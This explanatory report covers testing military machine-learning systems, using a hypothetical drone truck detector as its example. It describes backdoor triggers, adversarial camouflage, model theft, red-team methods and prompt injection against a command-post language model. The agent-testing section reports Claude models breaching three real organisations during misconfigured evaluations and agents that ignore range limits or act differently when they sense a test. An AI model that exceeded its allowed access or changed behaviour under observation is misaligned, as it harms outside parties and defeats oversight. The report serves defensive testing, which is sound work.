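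Without that access, the army can still test the defences around the model. The National Academies committee considers it impossible in practice to test every trigger. It recommends simulating a backdoor attack and checking whether a separate monitor detects the failure. For the drone, testers could make the detector stop reporting trucks whenever a chosen pattern appears, then check whether the monitor or the crew detects the failure.

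### Which threats are realistic?

An enemy who wants to blind the drone may find it cheaper and more dependable to steal a password, jam the radio or bribe a mechanic than to attack the model mathematically. The National Academies committee concluded that the most likely risks to AI-enabled systems come through cyber access to their data, models, software or outputs. It added that traditional threats, such as software flaws and insiders, frequently outweigh the new ones. Much of the research on attacking models assumes unimpeded access to them, which the committee thought unlikely given the normal protections of a deployed Air Force system.

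Fixing ordinary security faults first makes sense because one repair often blocks several attacks. If a mechanic's account can no longer write to the model's folder, an attacker can't use that account to replace the model, install a backdoored version or change a threshold stored in the folder.

The argument is weaker for attacks that need no access to the deployed system. The committee makes exceptions for inversion and manipulation of the surroundings, and notes that an attack designed on an accessible model may transfer to a protected one. A language model that processes captured documents takes in text written by the enemy in normal use. Protections around a fielded drone come too late to keep poisoned pictures out of the training set, and a dishonest contractor employee already has unimpeded access to the model.

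An attack on the model may also be worth the extra effort because it is harder to notice. If an intruder shuts down the drone's software, the crew will notice and switch to binoculars. But if a painted roof hides a truck, the screen looks the same as it would over an empty road, and the crew may go on trusting the system for weeks.

An enemy can also combine the two kinds of attack. The committee recommended research on enemies who use only camouflage and deception, and on enemies who first break into the network and then attack the model. In the drone's case, an intruder could copy the model and its threshold, leave without changing anything, and use the copy to design a roof pattern. A cyber test that looked only for damaged files would miss the intrusion.

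## How does a test team assess the cybersecurity of a machine-learning component?

If one team tests the drone's computer security and another tests its model, each may see only half of a combined attack, such as copying the model to design a roof pattern that fools it. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Martinez and colleagues, 2023) describes an eight-step method from Sandia National Laboratories that covers both. It adapts the usual procedure of a red team, a group that plays the attacker to find weaknesses, and assumes that a conventional cyber test of the whole system takes place alongside. Smith and colleagues call it an initial process and report no trial of it, so the case for it rests on its design.

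### Choosing the attackers and the team

To tie the assessment to the system's purpose, the people responsible for the mission first list their concerns and rate the consequences before testers begin work on the drone. The reconnaissance platoon's commander might rate a convoy that passes without a warning as the most serious, and a false report that sends a company down the wrong road as less serious.

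The team and the system's owner then agree on a threat model, a description of each attacker's goal, knowledge and access. The army might choose a saboteur with paint but no network access, a mechanic with an account on a maintenance laptop, and an engineer who works for the contractor. A team that plays only the mechanic could accurately report that all its attacks failed, even if the saboteur's paint would have worked. The team and the owner also agree on rules of engagement, which state what the testers may attack and when they must stop.

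The second step is to staff the team with experts in machine learning, in attacks on it, and in the mission. Smith and colleagues want the team to be independent of the developers and the mission staff, so that testers don't have to fear for their careers or working relationships. However, Smith's slides on the method list the model's developer as a possible team member. The army could keep the team independent and still use the developers' knowledge by letting them answer questions but not choose tests or edit findings. For example, a developer can immediately tell the team that the software crops the outer edge of each picture, which outsiders might need days to discover.

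### Finding the model and its data

In the third step, the team reads the documents, interviews developers and searches public sources before it interacts with the system. If a contractor's engineer has named the public model that the detector was built on in a conference talk, the team can download that model and design attacks on it.

The fourth step is to find every place where somebody could influence the model. Sometimes the team first has to establish whether there is a model. The software libraries that a program loads can reveal one. For example, PyTorch and TensorFlow are common toolkits for neural networks, so if the team found either in the route planner that the contractor described as hand-written, it would have reason to ask whether the planner uses a neural network.

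For the detector, testers can map the route one picture takes from the camera to the officer. It passes through the cropping software, the network, the list of class names, the position software, the radio and the command system's display threshold. At each point, they ask who can read or change the data. They can check the map by altering one item at a time on a test copy. If they rename "truck" in the list of class names and the reports stay the same, the drone is probably reading a different file, and the map is wrong.

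### Three assessments of one component

The fifth step has three parts. The first covers the infrastructure around the model: stored data, settings, libraries and the connections between them. For example, the team might find that the mechanic's account can change the command system's display threshold.

The second part looks for gaps in performance. The team compares the training data with data from the field, reviews the code and, if it can, independently retrains and retests the model. If 90 per cent of trucks in the open appear on the officer's screen but only 60 per cent of those along the shaded edge of a wood do, enemy drivers who notice this will stay close to the trees.

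The third part covers attacks on the model itself, such as evasion, poisoning and theft. The team uses the threat model to choose which ones to try. To simulate the saboteur's attack, the team designs a roof pattern and predicts that it will hide most trucks.

In the sixth step, the team runs the attacks and the difficult cases. Smith's slides suggest rating each attack on the model for ease, stealth, feasibility and effect. In this example, the roof pattern cuts the share of trucks that reach the screen to 36 per cent. Raising the threshold to 0.95 cuts it to 10 per cent.

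### From the model to the mission

In the seventh step, impact analysis, the team traces each finding from the model to the system and then to the concerns the commander listed at the start. Suppose the officer warns headquarters when at least three trucks appear on the screen, and the enemy sends a convoy of ten.

| Condition | Share of trucks that reach the screen | Chance of no convoy warning |
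|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 90% | Less than 0.001% |
| Woodland edge (performance gap) | 60% | 1.2% |
| Painted roofs (attack on the model) | 36% | 24% |
| Painted roofs at the woodland edge | 24% | 56% |
| Threshold raised to 0.95 (infrastructure) | 10% | 93% |

The model's woodland gap is large but hardly affects this mission. It would matter much more to a commander who needed to know how many trucks were in the convoy. The raised threshold is the most dangerous finding and the easiest to fix, because an administrator only has to remove one permission.

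The fourth row assumes that the effects of paint and shade multiply. Neither looks disastrous alone, but together they hide the convoy more often than not, so testers need to try combinations. All these figures treat each truck as an independent trial, but ten trucks with the same pattern under the same sun may well be detected or missed together. If the pattern hid either all ten or none, the chance of no warning in the open would be 64 per cent, not 24.

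The team then proposes repairs and may return to any earlier step if the analysis exposes something new.

### What the final report has to admit

In the eighth step, the team writes a report with enough detail for others to repeat the attacks. The report must also list what the team could not assess and the risk this leaves. Smith and colleagues rate how much each part of the assessment depends on particular resources. "Critical" means the team cannot complete that part satisfactorily without the resource.

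| Resource | Infrastructure | Performance | Attacks on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Low | Critical | Critical |
| Evaluation data | Low | Critical | Critical |
| Model's source code | Medium | Critical | High |
| Trained model | Medium | High | Critical |
| Model as deployed | Critical | High | High |
| Operational environment | Critical | Low | Low |

With a sealed package, the army has only the last two resources, so by these ratings it could complete only the infrastructure part. The ratings understate what the army can learn from a successful attack. If a pattern hides trucks during a flight, that is a valid finding even if the testers know little or nothing about the training data. The missing data matters far more when an attack fails, because the testers cannot tell whether the model is strong or their attack was weak.

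The "low" rating for the operational environment under performance is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the method, under which testers must compare the training data with data from where the system will be used. Smith and colleagues allow substitutes where the original data are unavailable. The army could use its own pictures to look for performance gaps, but it could not then tell whether the contractor's data caused them.

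A scoring guide in the same work rates performance risk as high, medium or low in four areas: data, model evaluation, monitoring in service, and trust. A contractor that withholds its data automatically gets a high-risk rating for data. A low-risk rating for trust requires explanations that an expert has checked, defences against attack and a measure of uncertainty in the model's outputs. The scores mostly reflect how well the developers have documented and examined the model, and do not predict how often an attack will succeed.

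### Fitting the method into the Pentagon's cyber tests

For years, the Pentagon divided cyber testing into six phases, and a Department of Defense (2019) supplement on cloud systems builds on them. Version 3 of the department's cyber developmental test guidebook, published in June 2025, dropped the six phases, according to *Assessing DoD Mission Resilience* (Standard, 2025), a set of slides from the Pentagon's developmental test office. The guidebook's guidance on AI-enabled systems was to follow in a separate online appendix that August.

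The binding rules are in the Department of War's *DoW Manual 5000.103, Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), which took effect in February 2026. It replaces the phases with a repeating cycle, and the Sandia steps fit into that cycle roughly as follows.

| Stage of the cycle | Sandia steps | Work on the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Scope, team, information gathering | Choose attackers and list what the contract must supply |
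| Prepare | Discovery, assessment | Map the picture's route and design the roof pattern |
| Execute | Exploitation | Change the threshold on a test copy and fly over painted trucks |
| Evaluate | Impact analysis | Calculate the chance of a missed convoy |
| Report | Final report | Record results, repairs and untested parts |

A cyber working group leads the planning. It studies the requirements, the threats, earlier test results, the most important functions and the attack surface, which is every route by which an attacker could reach the system. It combines these in a mission-based cyber risk assessment, which includes a wargame in which people play attackers, defenders, operators and design engineers. For the drone, a machine-learning expert in the group could suggest the painted roof before anyone paid for a test flight. The Department of War tells the group to include AI experts "as appropriate",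 which leaves the decision to each programme.

The manual's treatment of AI is thin. Its entry on the attack surface of AI tells testers to consider poisoned training data and parameters, altered analytics "and other attacks", and theft of the model. It does not name adversarial inputs such as painted roofs. A second list describes 26 types of cyber test, none specifically for machine-learning models. One of them, threat hunting, includes automated fuzzing to deliver hidden triggers, but random inputs would almost never set off the 32-pixel backdoor described earlier. A team could follow both lists in full and still not test the model against deliberate deception.

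Several of the general rules do help. The testers must be independent of the developers, and the government must at least observe every cyber test the contractor runs. Testers may not leave out a component because they already know it will fail, and they must record any departure from the plan. Where applicable, the contract should provide the source code or the right to reverse-engineer the software.

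Standard's slides also show how to write testable requirements, using an invented network for emergency vehicles as an example. After a compromise, a vehicle's equipment must switch to a limited mode within 60 seconds, keep sending its location with a delay of no more than 10 seconds, and try to restore full service within 15 minutes of the repair. The army could similarly require the drone to stop reporting and warn its crew within 60 seconds of finding an altered model file. To test this, the team would send the drone a doctored update, as the slides suggest for the emergency network.

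Another requirement in that example, to detect compromise attempts "with 95% accuracy", is a poor template. If 1 event in 1,000 is an attack, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 99.9 per cent accurate but detects no attacks. The requirement should set separate limits for missed attacks and false alarms.

Operational testers have their own cyber guidebook. DAU says that following it will be a key factor in judging whether test plans for programmes on the central oversight list are adequate.

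### How often does the attack work?

An attack that works only 1 per cent of the time can still be dangerous if the attacker can repeat it. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all 100 out of 100 fail is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, so the attacker has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

An average success rate of 1 per cent can also arise when testers design 100 roof patterns, of which 99 never work and one hides a truck on every flight. An enemy who finds that one pattern can paint it on every truck and succeed every time. Testers should therefore report the results for each pattern as well as the average.

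They also need to say where the attempts took place, because an enemy can make 20,000 attempts in 67 minutes on a captured drone, while each attempt on a road that the army is watching puts a truck at risk. The attacker's knowledge also changes the result, as in this invented set of tests.

| What the attacker has | Attempts on a captured drone or copy | Trucks hidden in flight, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
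| The drone's detections | 20,000 | 2 |
| Detections and scores | 20,000 | 9 |
| A copy of the model file | 500 | 26 |

If the team reported only the first row, a commander would read that the attack works 5 per cent of the time, even though an enemy with the model file would hide 65 per cent of the trucks with far less work.

Testers need to interpret failed attacks with the same care. If they make 50 independent attempts and all of them fail, the 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate is 5.8 per cent. If the true rate were that high, an enemy who tried 100 times would be more than 99 per cent likely to succeed at least once. To show that 100 attempts would give the enemy no more than a 10 per cent chance, with the same confidence, testers need about 2,840 consecutive failures. Even then, the result covers only the method they used, and a more skilled attacker may use a better one.

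The Department of War requires cyber test reports to describe the system's exact configuration, the attacker's techniques, how closely they represent a real threat, the evidence of success and the effect on the mission. Reports must also identify "white cards", which are steps that testers assumed had succeeded without carrying them out. For example, the army might give its red team the model file to save the weeks needed to steal it. The required data don't include the number of attempts, so the team has to add it. A useful finding would read: "With a copy of the model and 500 attempts on it per pattern, the red team hid 26 of 40 trucks. The theft of the copy was a white card."

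### Shared catalogues and tools

Testers can compare results more easily if they use the same name for the same attack. MITRE's ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) is a public catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI. It is a good source of ideas for the wargame and names for the report. But it covers only known attacks and does not include the likelihood that an attack will succeed against a particular model, so trying every relevant entry does not show that the detector is secure.

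The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) relies heavily on ATLAS. It is for the owners of AI systems and the officials who authorise those systems to operate. It matches threats to stages in a system's life and recommends security controls for each. These controls are best practices, and organisations choose the ones they consider suitable and feasible. They must use the system's security plan to record any departures from the normal set of controls, and must track any resulting risk until they have closed it.

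The guide also explains that a model can inherit protection from the computers around it. For example, an encrypted disk on the drone protects the model file, but it does not protect the model against a painted roof. The guide sets no expectations for a model's performance.

The Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a programme of the Pentagon's AI office, provides software for testing AI models, particularly those that classify images or detect objects. Shared tools let the contractor and the army run the same attack with the same settings. However, the army could not run attacks that need the model's parameters, because the package is sealed.

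SABER, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, aims to build a red team that can assess AI-enabled battlefield systems under operational conditions. This would address a weakness of much laboratory research, in which the attacker alters stored pictures and no equipment is tested in use. How useful SABER's findings are to a buyer will depend on the details discussed above, especially what the red team knew and how many attempts it made.

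### Language models that can act

The 2023 Sandia method does not include instructions hidden in text in its list of attacks, but its steps still work for a language model at the command post. The team maps everything the model reads and every action it can take, plants instructions in the material it reads, and watches for effects on its actions.

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, whereas a detector normally gives the same answer every time it receives exactly the same pixels. A planted instruction can fail nine times against a language model and work on the tenth, so testers have to run each attack many times and report how many runs they made.

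Suppose the model can propose changes to a target list, which an officer must approve. The team gives it 400 documents with planted instructions. The model follows the instructions in 12 of them, or 3 per cent, and the officer stops 8 of the resulting changes. The other four reach the list, so the attack affects the mission 1 per cent of the time. If that rate is right, an enemy who leaves 100 such documents to be found has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one false change through. But four successes are too few for a precise estimate. The true rate could plausibly be between 0.3 and 2.5 per cent, which would make the enemy's chance anywhere from about 24 to 92 per cent.

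An agent is a language model that can run commands, send messages or operate other software. Unlike the drone's detector, an agent can itself attack other systems during a test. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

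Cyber testers use ranges, which are isolated networks where they can attack copies of a system without harming the real one. The Department of War exempts tests on a closed range from the usual permissions to test or operate, and from the requirement to use a certified red team. That exemption makes sense only if the range really is closed. In an ordinary test, the people running the attack know where the range ends and have lists of the systems they may attack and those they must leave alone. An AI agent running the attack may misunderstand these lists, ignore them, or mistake a real company's server for part of the exercise.

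Testers therefore have to build the limits into the network as well as the instructions. If an agent tries to contact an outside address in 1 run in 1,000, the chance of at least one attempt over 2,000 independent runs is 86 per cent. When the range has no route to the internet, the attempt fails and the testers learn from it, but an open route may let it reach a computer outside the test.

Before the first run, testers should try to reach systems outside the range from the agent's own position on it, using every tool the agent will have. They should replace real passwords with false ones that work only inside the range, because a real one could still give access to an outside system if the isolation failed. They should keep the activity logs on a machine the agent cannot alter, and someone with the means and authority to stop the test should watch the logs while it runs. A review at the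 end of a long series of tests would come too late to prevent harm, and the evaluations that Anthropic disclosed in July dated back to April.

A closed range is also less realistic. The agent cannot download software or consult live maps, and it may behave differently if it detects that its surroundings are artificial. Testers can supply local copies of the services it needs, starting with the simplest, and recheck the isolation after adding each one.

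## When must a changed system be tested again, and by whom?

A test result applies to one version of the drone's detector, on one kind of processor, connected to particular systems and facing particular enemies. All of these will change over the years that the army keeps the drone. Retraining can alter the detector's output for any picture. Without retraining the network, the contractor may update the cropping software or move the package to a processor that rounds numbers differently. An ally may connect a new command system, or researchers may publish an attack that the army's red team never tried.

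Test results can also go out of date through drift, when performance falls although nobody has modified the system. Sometimes the pictures change, for example when snow falls or a worn lens reduces contrast. Sometimes the pictures look the same but the right answer is different. If the enemy starts parking inflatable trucks beside the road, the detector will report them with the same high scores it gives real trucks, and more of its reports will be wrong. A monitor that measures brightness and contrast might detect the snow or the worn lens, but not the decoys.

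### What regression testing has to record

Regression testing means repeating earlier tests after a change to see whether anything that worked has stopped working. With conventional software, engineers normally expect every old test to pass. But a retrained network will usually fail on a few pictures that the old one got right, so testers have to decide which new failures they can accept.

Overall accuracy is little help with that decision, because two versions with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. Suppose versions 1 and 2 of the detector each get 95 per cent of the same 2,000 pictures right, so each makes 100 mistakes. Both could get the same 100 pictures wrong, in which case the army has lost nothing, or version 2 could get up to 100 pictures wrong that version 1 got right.

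The new mistakes may also have something in common:

| Ground | Pictures | Mistakes by version 1 | Mistakes by version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 100 | 10 | 70 |
| Everything else | 1,900 | 90 | 30 |
| Total | 2,000 | 100 | 100 |

An army about to fight in winter should reject version 2, but would have no reason to do so if it saw only the bottom row.

Testers therefore need to keep the result for every picture. The record should include the picture, the conditions it shows, the right answer and who decided it, and each version's output and score. It should also identify the exact model, surrounding software, settings and processor. Testers can then list the pictures that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong, and look for a pattern.

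Comparing results picture by picture also makes small declines easier to detect. Suppose version 1 makes 100 mistakes and version 2 makes 120. If the army tested each version on a separate set of 2,000 pictures, two equally good versions would differ by at least 20 mistakes about one time in six. If it tested both on the same 2,000 pictures, it might find that 30 answers changed from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. Two equally good versions would produce a split at least that uneven among 40 changed answers only about once in 450 comparisons, so this is much stronger evidence of a decline.

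The pass mark should depend on the consequences of each mistake. The army might list 200 pictures, such as those of tanks in the open at close range, and reject any new version that gets one of them wrong when the old version got it right. It might tolerate up to 40 new mistakes among the remaining pictures.

If the army gives the contractor the pictures that version 2 got wrong, the contractor can add them to the training data, and version 3 may then get them right without improving on similar ones. The army can check for this by handing over only half of those pictures and comparing version 3's results on the two halves.

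Scoring many versions on the same pictures also inflates the best score. If the contractor submits 20 versions that are all really 95 per cent accurate and make unrelated mistakes, the best will score about 95.9 per cent on average, through luck alone. The army should therefore confirm the winner's score on fresh pictures.

### A rule for retesting

At 0.2 seconds per picture, the detector can process all 2,000 stored pictures in under seven minutes. A trial with a reconnaissance platoon may take months to arrange. A sensible rule therefore starts with the cheap tests and uses their results to decide whether the costly ones are necessary. For the drone, it might look like this:

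| Change | Model test | Integration test | Cyber test | Operational test | Evidence to reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system patch | Regression set | Short message check | Scan for flaws | Only if outputs change | Nearly all, if outputs match |
| New display threshold | None | Replay recorded contacts | Check who can alter it | If officers see many more or fewer contacts | Model accuracy |
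| Retrained network | Regression set and fresh pictures | Replay recorded contacts | Repeat attacks on the model | If important results change | Radio range and most software security results |
| New camera or processor | Same scenes on the new hardware | Speed and timing | Check the new parts | If speed or picture quality changes | Review of the training data |
| New connected system | None | Full test of the connection | Look for new routes in | Joint task with real users | Model accuracy |
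| New published attack | None | None | Try the attack | If it works | Everything except claims of resistance |
| New region, season or enemy | New pictures from there | Only if message contents change | Revise the list of attackers | Yes | Message formats, software security |

Evidence remains usable when nothing that could affect the result has changed. Testers can sometimes check this directly. If the detector gives exactly the same scores for all 2,000 pictures after an operating system patch, the patch very probably has not affected the model. They can't use this check to clear a retrained network, because nearly all its scores will differ at least slightly. Results that seem unrelated to the model can also depend on it, such as the drone's restart time, which may increase if the new network is larger.

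The size of a change is a poor guide to how much retesting it needs. Changing one number, the display threshold, can hide dozens of real targets, while adding thousands of lines of code to the maintenance software may leave every report unchanged.

Small losses can also accumulate. If a rule allows each version to be up to half a percentage point less accurate than the one before, ten updates can lower the detector's accuracy from 95 to 90 per cent. Testers should therefore compare every new version both with its predecessor and with the last version that went through an operational test.

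The contract should specify who applies the rule. The contractor knows most about each change but saves money by calling it minor. The army could require the contractor to report every change, however small, and let its own testers decide which row of the table applies. American policy is looser. Programmes on the software pathway must deliver new releases at least once a year, according to DAU's *Software Acquisition*. They must support them with automated cyber tests and add other testing "where appropriate", which leaves a lot to each programme's judgement.

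### Monitoring in the field

The crew can often spot a false report by looking at the picture. Missed trucks are much harder to monitor, because they produce no report to check. To estimate the miss rate, people have to label a random sample of the drone's recorded pictures, including those where the detector found nothing.

Suppose the army labels enough pictures each week to find 200 different trucks. The detector missed 5 per cent of trucks in earlier tests, so the army expects about 10 misses a week. If it investigates whenever there are 17 or more, an unchanged detector will cause a false alarm about once in 42 weeks. If the miss rate doubles to 10 per cent, the army has a 79 per cent chance of noticing in the first week.

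The labelling is tedious but feasible. If one picture in 20 shows a truck, the staff have to look at 4,000 pictures a week, which takes about five and a half hours at 5 seconds each. However, they can count only the trucks that a person can see in the picture. Both the detector and the labeller may miss a well-camouflaged truck, and the army will then learn about it only from a patrol or another sensor.

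The army can collect other signals automatically, such as the average score, the number of contacts per hour and how often officers reject a report. A change in any of them can have more than one cause. If contacts fall by half, the detector may have got worse or the enemy may have left. These signals still help the army decide when to label more pictures.

### Staged release and rollback

An army can limit the damage from a bad update by releasing it gradually. The new version can first run in shadow mode, where it processes the same pictures as the old version but only the old version's reports reach the officer. If the drone's processor cannot run both, testers can replay the day's recordings through the new version on the ground.

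The new version then goes to a few drones. Suppose the army has 200 drones that each pass over 20 trucks a week, and it updates 10 of them. Those 10 will pass over 200 trucks in a week, which is enough for the labelling scheme above to reveal a doubled miss rate. A fault that affects 1 truck in 1,000 has only an 18 per cent chance of appearing in that week. Once all 200 drones have the update, the weekly chance rises to 98 per cent. Staged release therefore protects well against common faults but poorly against rare ones. The first drones should also come from varied conditions, because 10 drones from one desert base would not show how the update performs in snow.

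Rollback, which means returning to the previous version after a problem, is easy to get wrong. When the army adopted version 2, it might have lowered the command system's threshold from 0.8 to 0.64 to suit the new scores. If it restores version 1 but not the old threshold, officers will see many weak contacts that the old threshold hid. The old version may also contain a security flaw that the update fixed. Before the release, the army should practise the rollback, including restoring all the settings, and measure how long it takes to reach drones that are out of radio contact.

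### Continuous authorisation to operate

Retesting every change would be impractical if each one also needed a new authorisation to operate, the formal permission to connect to a military network. MeriTalk reported that many defence agencies told the Pentagon this permission was the slowest step in developing and deploying software. According to an industry playbook cited by FedTech (2025), the first authorisation takes six months to three years and sometimes costs more than $1.5 million per system.

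With continuous authorisation, the official approves the process for producing and checking releases instead of reviewing each release. The U.S. Army's *Army Transition to Continuous Authority to Operate* (2024) lists the main components: an existing authorisation, certified development platforms and pipelines, release management and continuous monitoring. A pipeline is a chain of tools that builds, tests and delivers software, largely automatically. Its gates block any release that does not meet set thresholds.

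These gates work well for faults that a program can recognise, such as a library with a known security flaw. But a pipeline that scans code for flaws would still pass version 2 of the detector, despite its 70 mistakes in snow. The army could add its regression set as another gate, with a separate limit for each kind of ground. The army's pipeline still could not check how the contractor made the network, because the contractor trains it elsewhere and delivers only the finished package.

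Pentagon policy has moved steadily in this direction. In September 2025 the department announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which has five phases from design to operations and favours automation and continuous monitoring over periodic checklists. The Department of War's latest step is *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that its chief information officer signed on 31 August and that took effect on 8 September. It covers nearly all the department's software, including software embedded in equipment, but excludes early research and prototypes until they move into acquisition or use.

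The Department of War now expects testing to be continuous rather than confined to "final gates". Operational testers must accept automated test results and data from systems in use as evidence, provided the data are realistic enough. Programmes must still hold periodic, independent government cyber tests, though the department's instruction does not specify an interval. Software must also meet resilience requirements, including rollback and recovery.

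For each AI-enabled capability, the buying organisation must define measurable benchmarks, verify them before deployment and monitor them continuously in use. These duties are sensible, but the instruction doesn't define which changes to a model count as a new deployment, so it is unclear whether a retrained model must be verified again. Continuous monitoring is also difficult, because although software can measure the detector's speed automatically, somebody has to label pictures to measure the share of trucks it finds.

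The instruction also calls for a record of AI models, versions and important datasets, but only those that programmes use "to generate or test software". A contractor could reasonably read this as covering an AI coding assistant but not the detector. An army that wants a version history for the detector should require one in the contract.

### Who is left to test

The contractor and the programme's own testers can run the regression set, and the service's operational test agency can organise the flights. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's central office for overseeing such tests, has much less capacity than before. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, according to Military Times. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) breaks the posts down by unit:

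| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The May figures add up to only 89. The reorganisation also abolished two directorates, and their posts may account for the other 37.

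Of the 15 posts restored since June 2025, 10 went to space and cyber and one went to land warfare, the unit that would most naturally oversee an army drone. The office could therefore examine the drone's network security with almost as many cyber staff as it once had, but to judge whether the drone finds trucks, it has about a quarter of its former land warfare posts.

The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. The drop is not entirely due to the cuts, since some programmes had finished testing, the services had cancelled or merged others, and the office had decided that some no longer needed oversight. Even so, there are now about 3.8 programmes for each authorised civilian post, up from 2.1. This ratio is a rough guide, because the posts include administrative staff and exclude military officers.

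The staff who assess individual programmes told GAO that they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. Military Times reports that they named electronic warfare as one gap in their expertise, and a proper resilience test of the drone would involve jamming. The office also ended its support contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation that manages its test data, and its staff lost access to those data for about two months. This is a particular problem for retesting, because testers need the earlier results to identify answers that were right before the system changed and are now wrong.

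In fiscal year 2024 Congress gave the office $10.6 million to oversee more middle-tier programmes, but in February 2026 it still oversaw only 15 of about 110. GAO asked Congress to consider whether the law should explicitly require some form of oversight for such programmes, but made no formal recommendations in this review.

### Speed against independent testing

In a November 2025 speech quoted by Military Times, Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Soldiers who wait two years for a perfect detector must use binoculars in the meantime, and an enemy may have changed its vehicles by the time the detector arrives. Hegseth's memorandum on the test office projected savings of $300 million a year. The department defended the cuts as "rooting out redundancies", according to a CNN story that KTVZ republished.

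Officials who spoke to CNN replied that the office is not redundant, because no other body independently audits equipment for all the services. They added that it has no legal power to stop a programme when it finds a problem. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which failed its tests. Senator Warren's office (2026) recalls this history in a letter calling on Hegseth to reverse the cuts. The senator's office also argues that the department is not complying with a recent law that requires it to request enough money for the testing office to do its duties.

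The department and its critics disagree partly about quantities that an army could estimate. Suppose version 1 of the detector finds 80 per cent of trucks, and the contractor expects version 2 to find 90 per cent. A proper test would take 60 days, during which the drones will pass over 500 trucks. If version 2 performs as expected, the army will find 50 fewer trucks by waiting for the test. If version 2 has a serious fault and finds only 40 per cent, the army will find 200 fewer by releasing it untested. Immediate release therefore finds more trucks on average if the chance of such a fault is below 20 per cent.

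Monitoring and rollback strengthen the case for immediate release. If the army discovers the fault after 10 days and restores version 1, it loses about 33 detections instead of 200, and immediate release is better even if the chance of a fault is as high as 60 per cent. The case is therefore strong for systems whose faults show quickly and do limited harm, but much weaker for a weapon that might fire on the wrong vehicle, because rollback cannot undo the harm.

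The calculation also needs an unbiased estimate of how often new versions have serious faults. Both the contractor and a programme manager under orders to deliver quickly have an incentive to understate that figure. Independent testers who have examined many programmes are the best source for it. Cutting the number of these testers saves money at first but later makes the risk harder to judge.

In its December 2025 review of test policy, GAO favoured earlier, repeated testing, which could serve both sides. GAO says the department agreed with seven of the review's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. Senator Warren's office says the department had not addressed any of them by 12 August 2026.

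### The test office's reports disappear from view

The Pentagon's testing office cannot stop a programme, so it depends on people reading its findings. *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (The Straits Times, 2026, from Bloomberg) describes how the office's director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of its unclassified annual reports on 30 July 2026. Readers now need a military access card, which requires an FBI background check. The department said that foreign adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified details into profiles of American weaknesses.

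That worry is reasonable in principle, but it is a weak reason to withdraw old reports. One report might give the range at which a drone loses its radio link, and another the kind of jamming that a related system cannot withstand. But anyone who wanted the old reports has had years to copy them, and POGO, a group that monitors the US government, has put copies online. POGO found on 17 August that anyone who knew the addresses could still open the files on the department's own site, because the office had removed only the links.

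POGO also argues that the removal appears to break the law. One statute requires the office to give Congress an unclassified version of its annual report that needs no special handling, and another requires the Pentagon to post such reports on a public website. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded an explanation by 26 August.

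Future reports matter more than the old ones. If they remain available only to people with an access card, a small allied army considering the same drone may have only the seller's account of how it performed.

### Mystic Depot

The government also wants to automate more of the testing. In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for an "evaluation harness", in a project called Mystic Depot. A harness is software that connects a model to a set of tests, runs them and reports the results. The harness should work with any contractor's AI and assess new models as they are released, according to *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026).

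The harness should compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two together. It should also run repeatable simulations of stress and failing networks, and launch automated attacks. For the drone's retests, it could give the army one place to run every new version under the same conditions, and a result that does not come from the contractor. However, the example attacks mostly suit language models, so someone would have to add fog, jamming and painted roofs to test the detector.

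The request also covers methods for creating benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with scoring rules. ExecutiveGov (2026) reports that the benchmarks should work at unclassified, secret and top secret levels, resist gaming, and change as models and requirements do. Developers would set a baseline with openly available models so that a score of, say, 80 per cent could be compared with it.

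The accounts of the request date from before its 24 March deadline, so they describe what the government wanted, not what it has bought. They call the benchmarks "government-defined", but that does not mean the government would own them. If a company writes the tests and keeps the rights to them, the army may not be able to give them to an independent laboratory or change them when the enemy changes its trucks. If that company also sells models, it would know in advance which tests its own products must pass.
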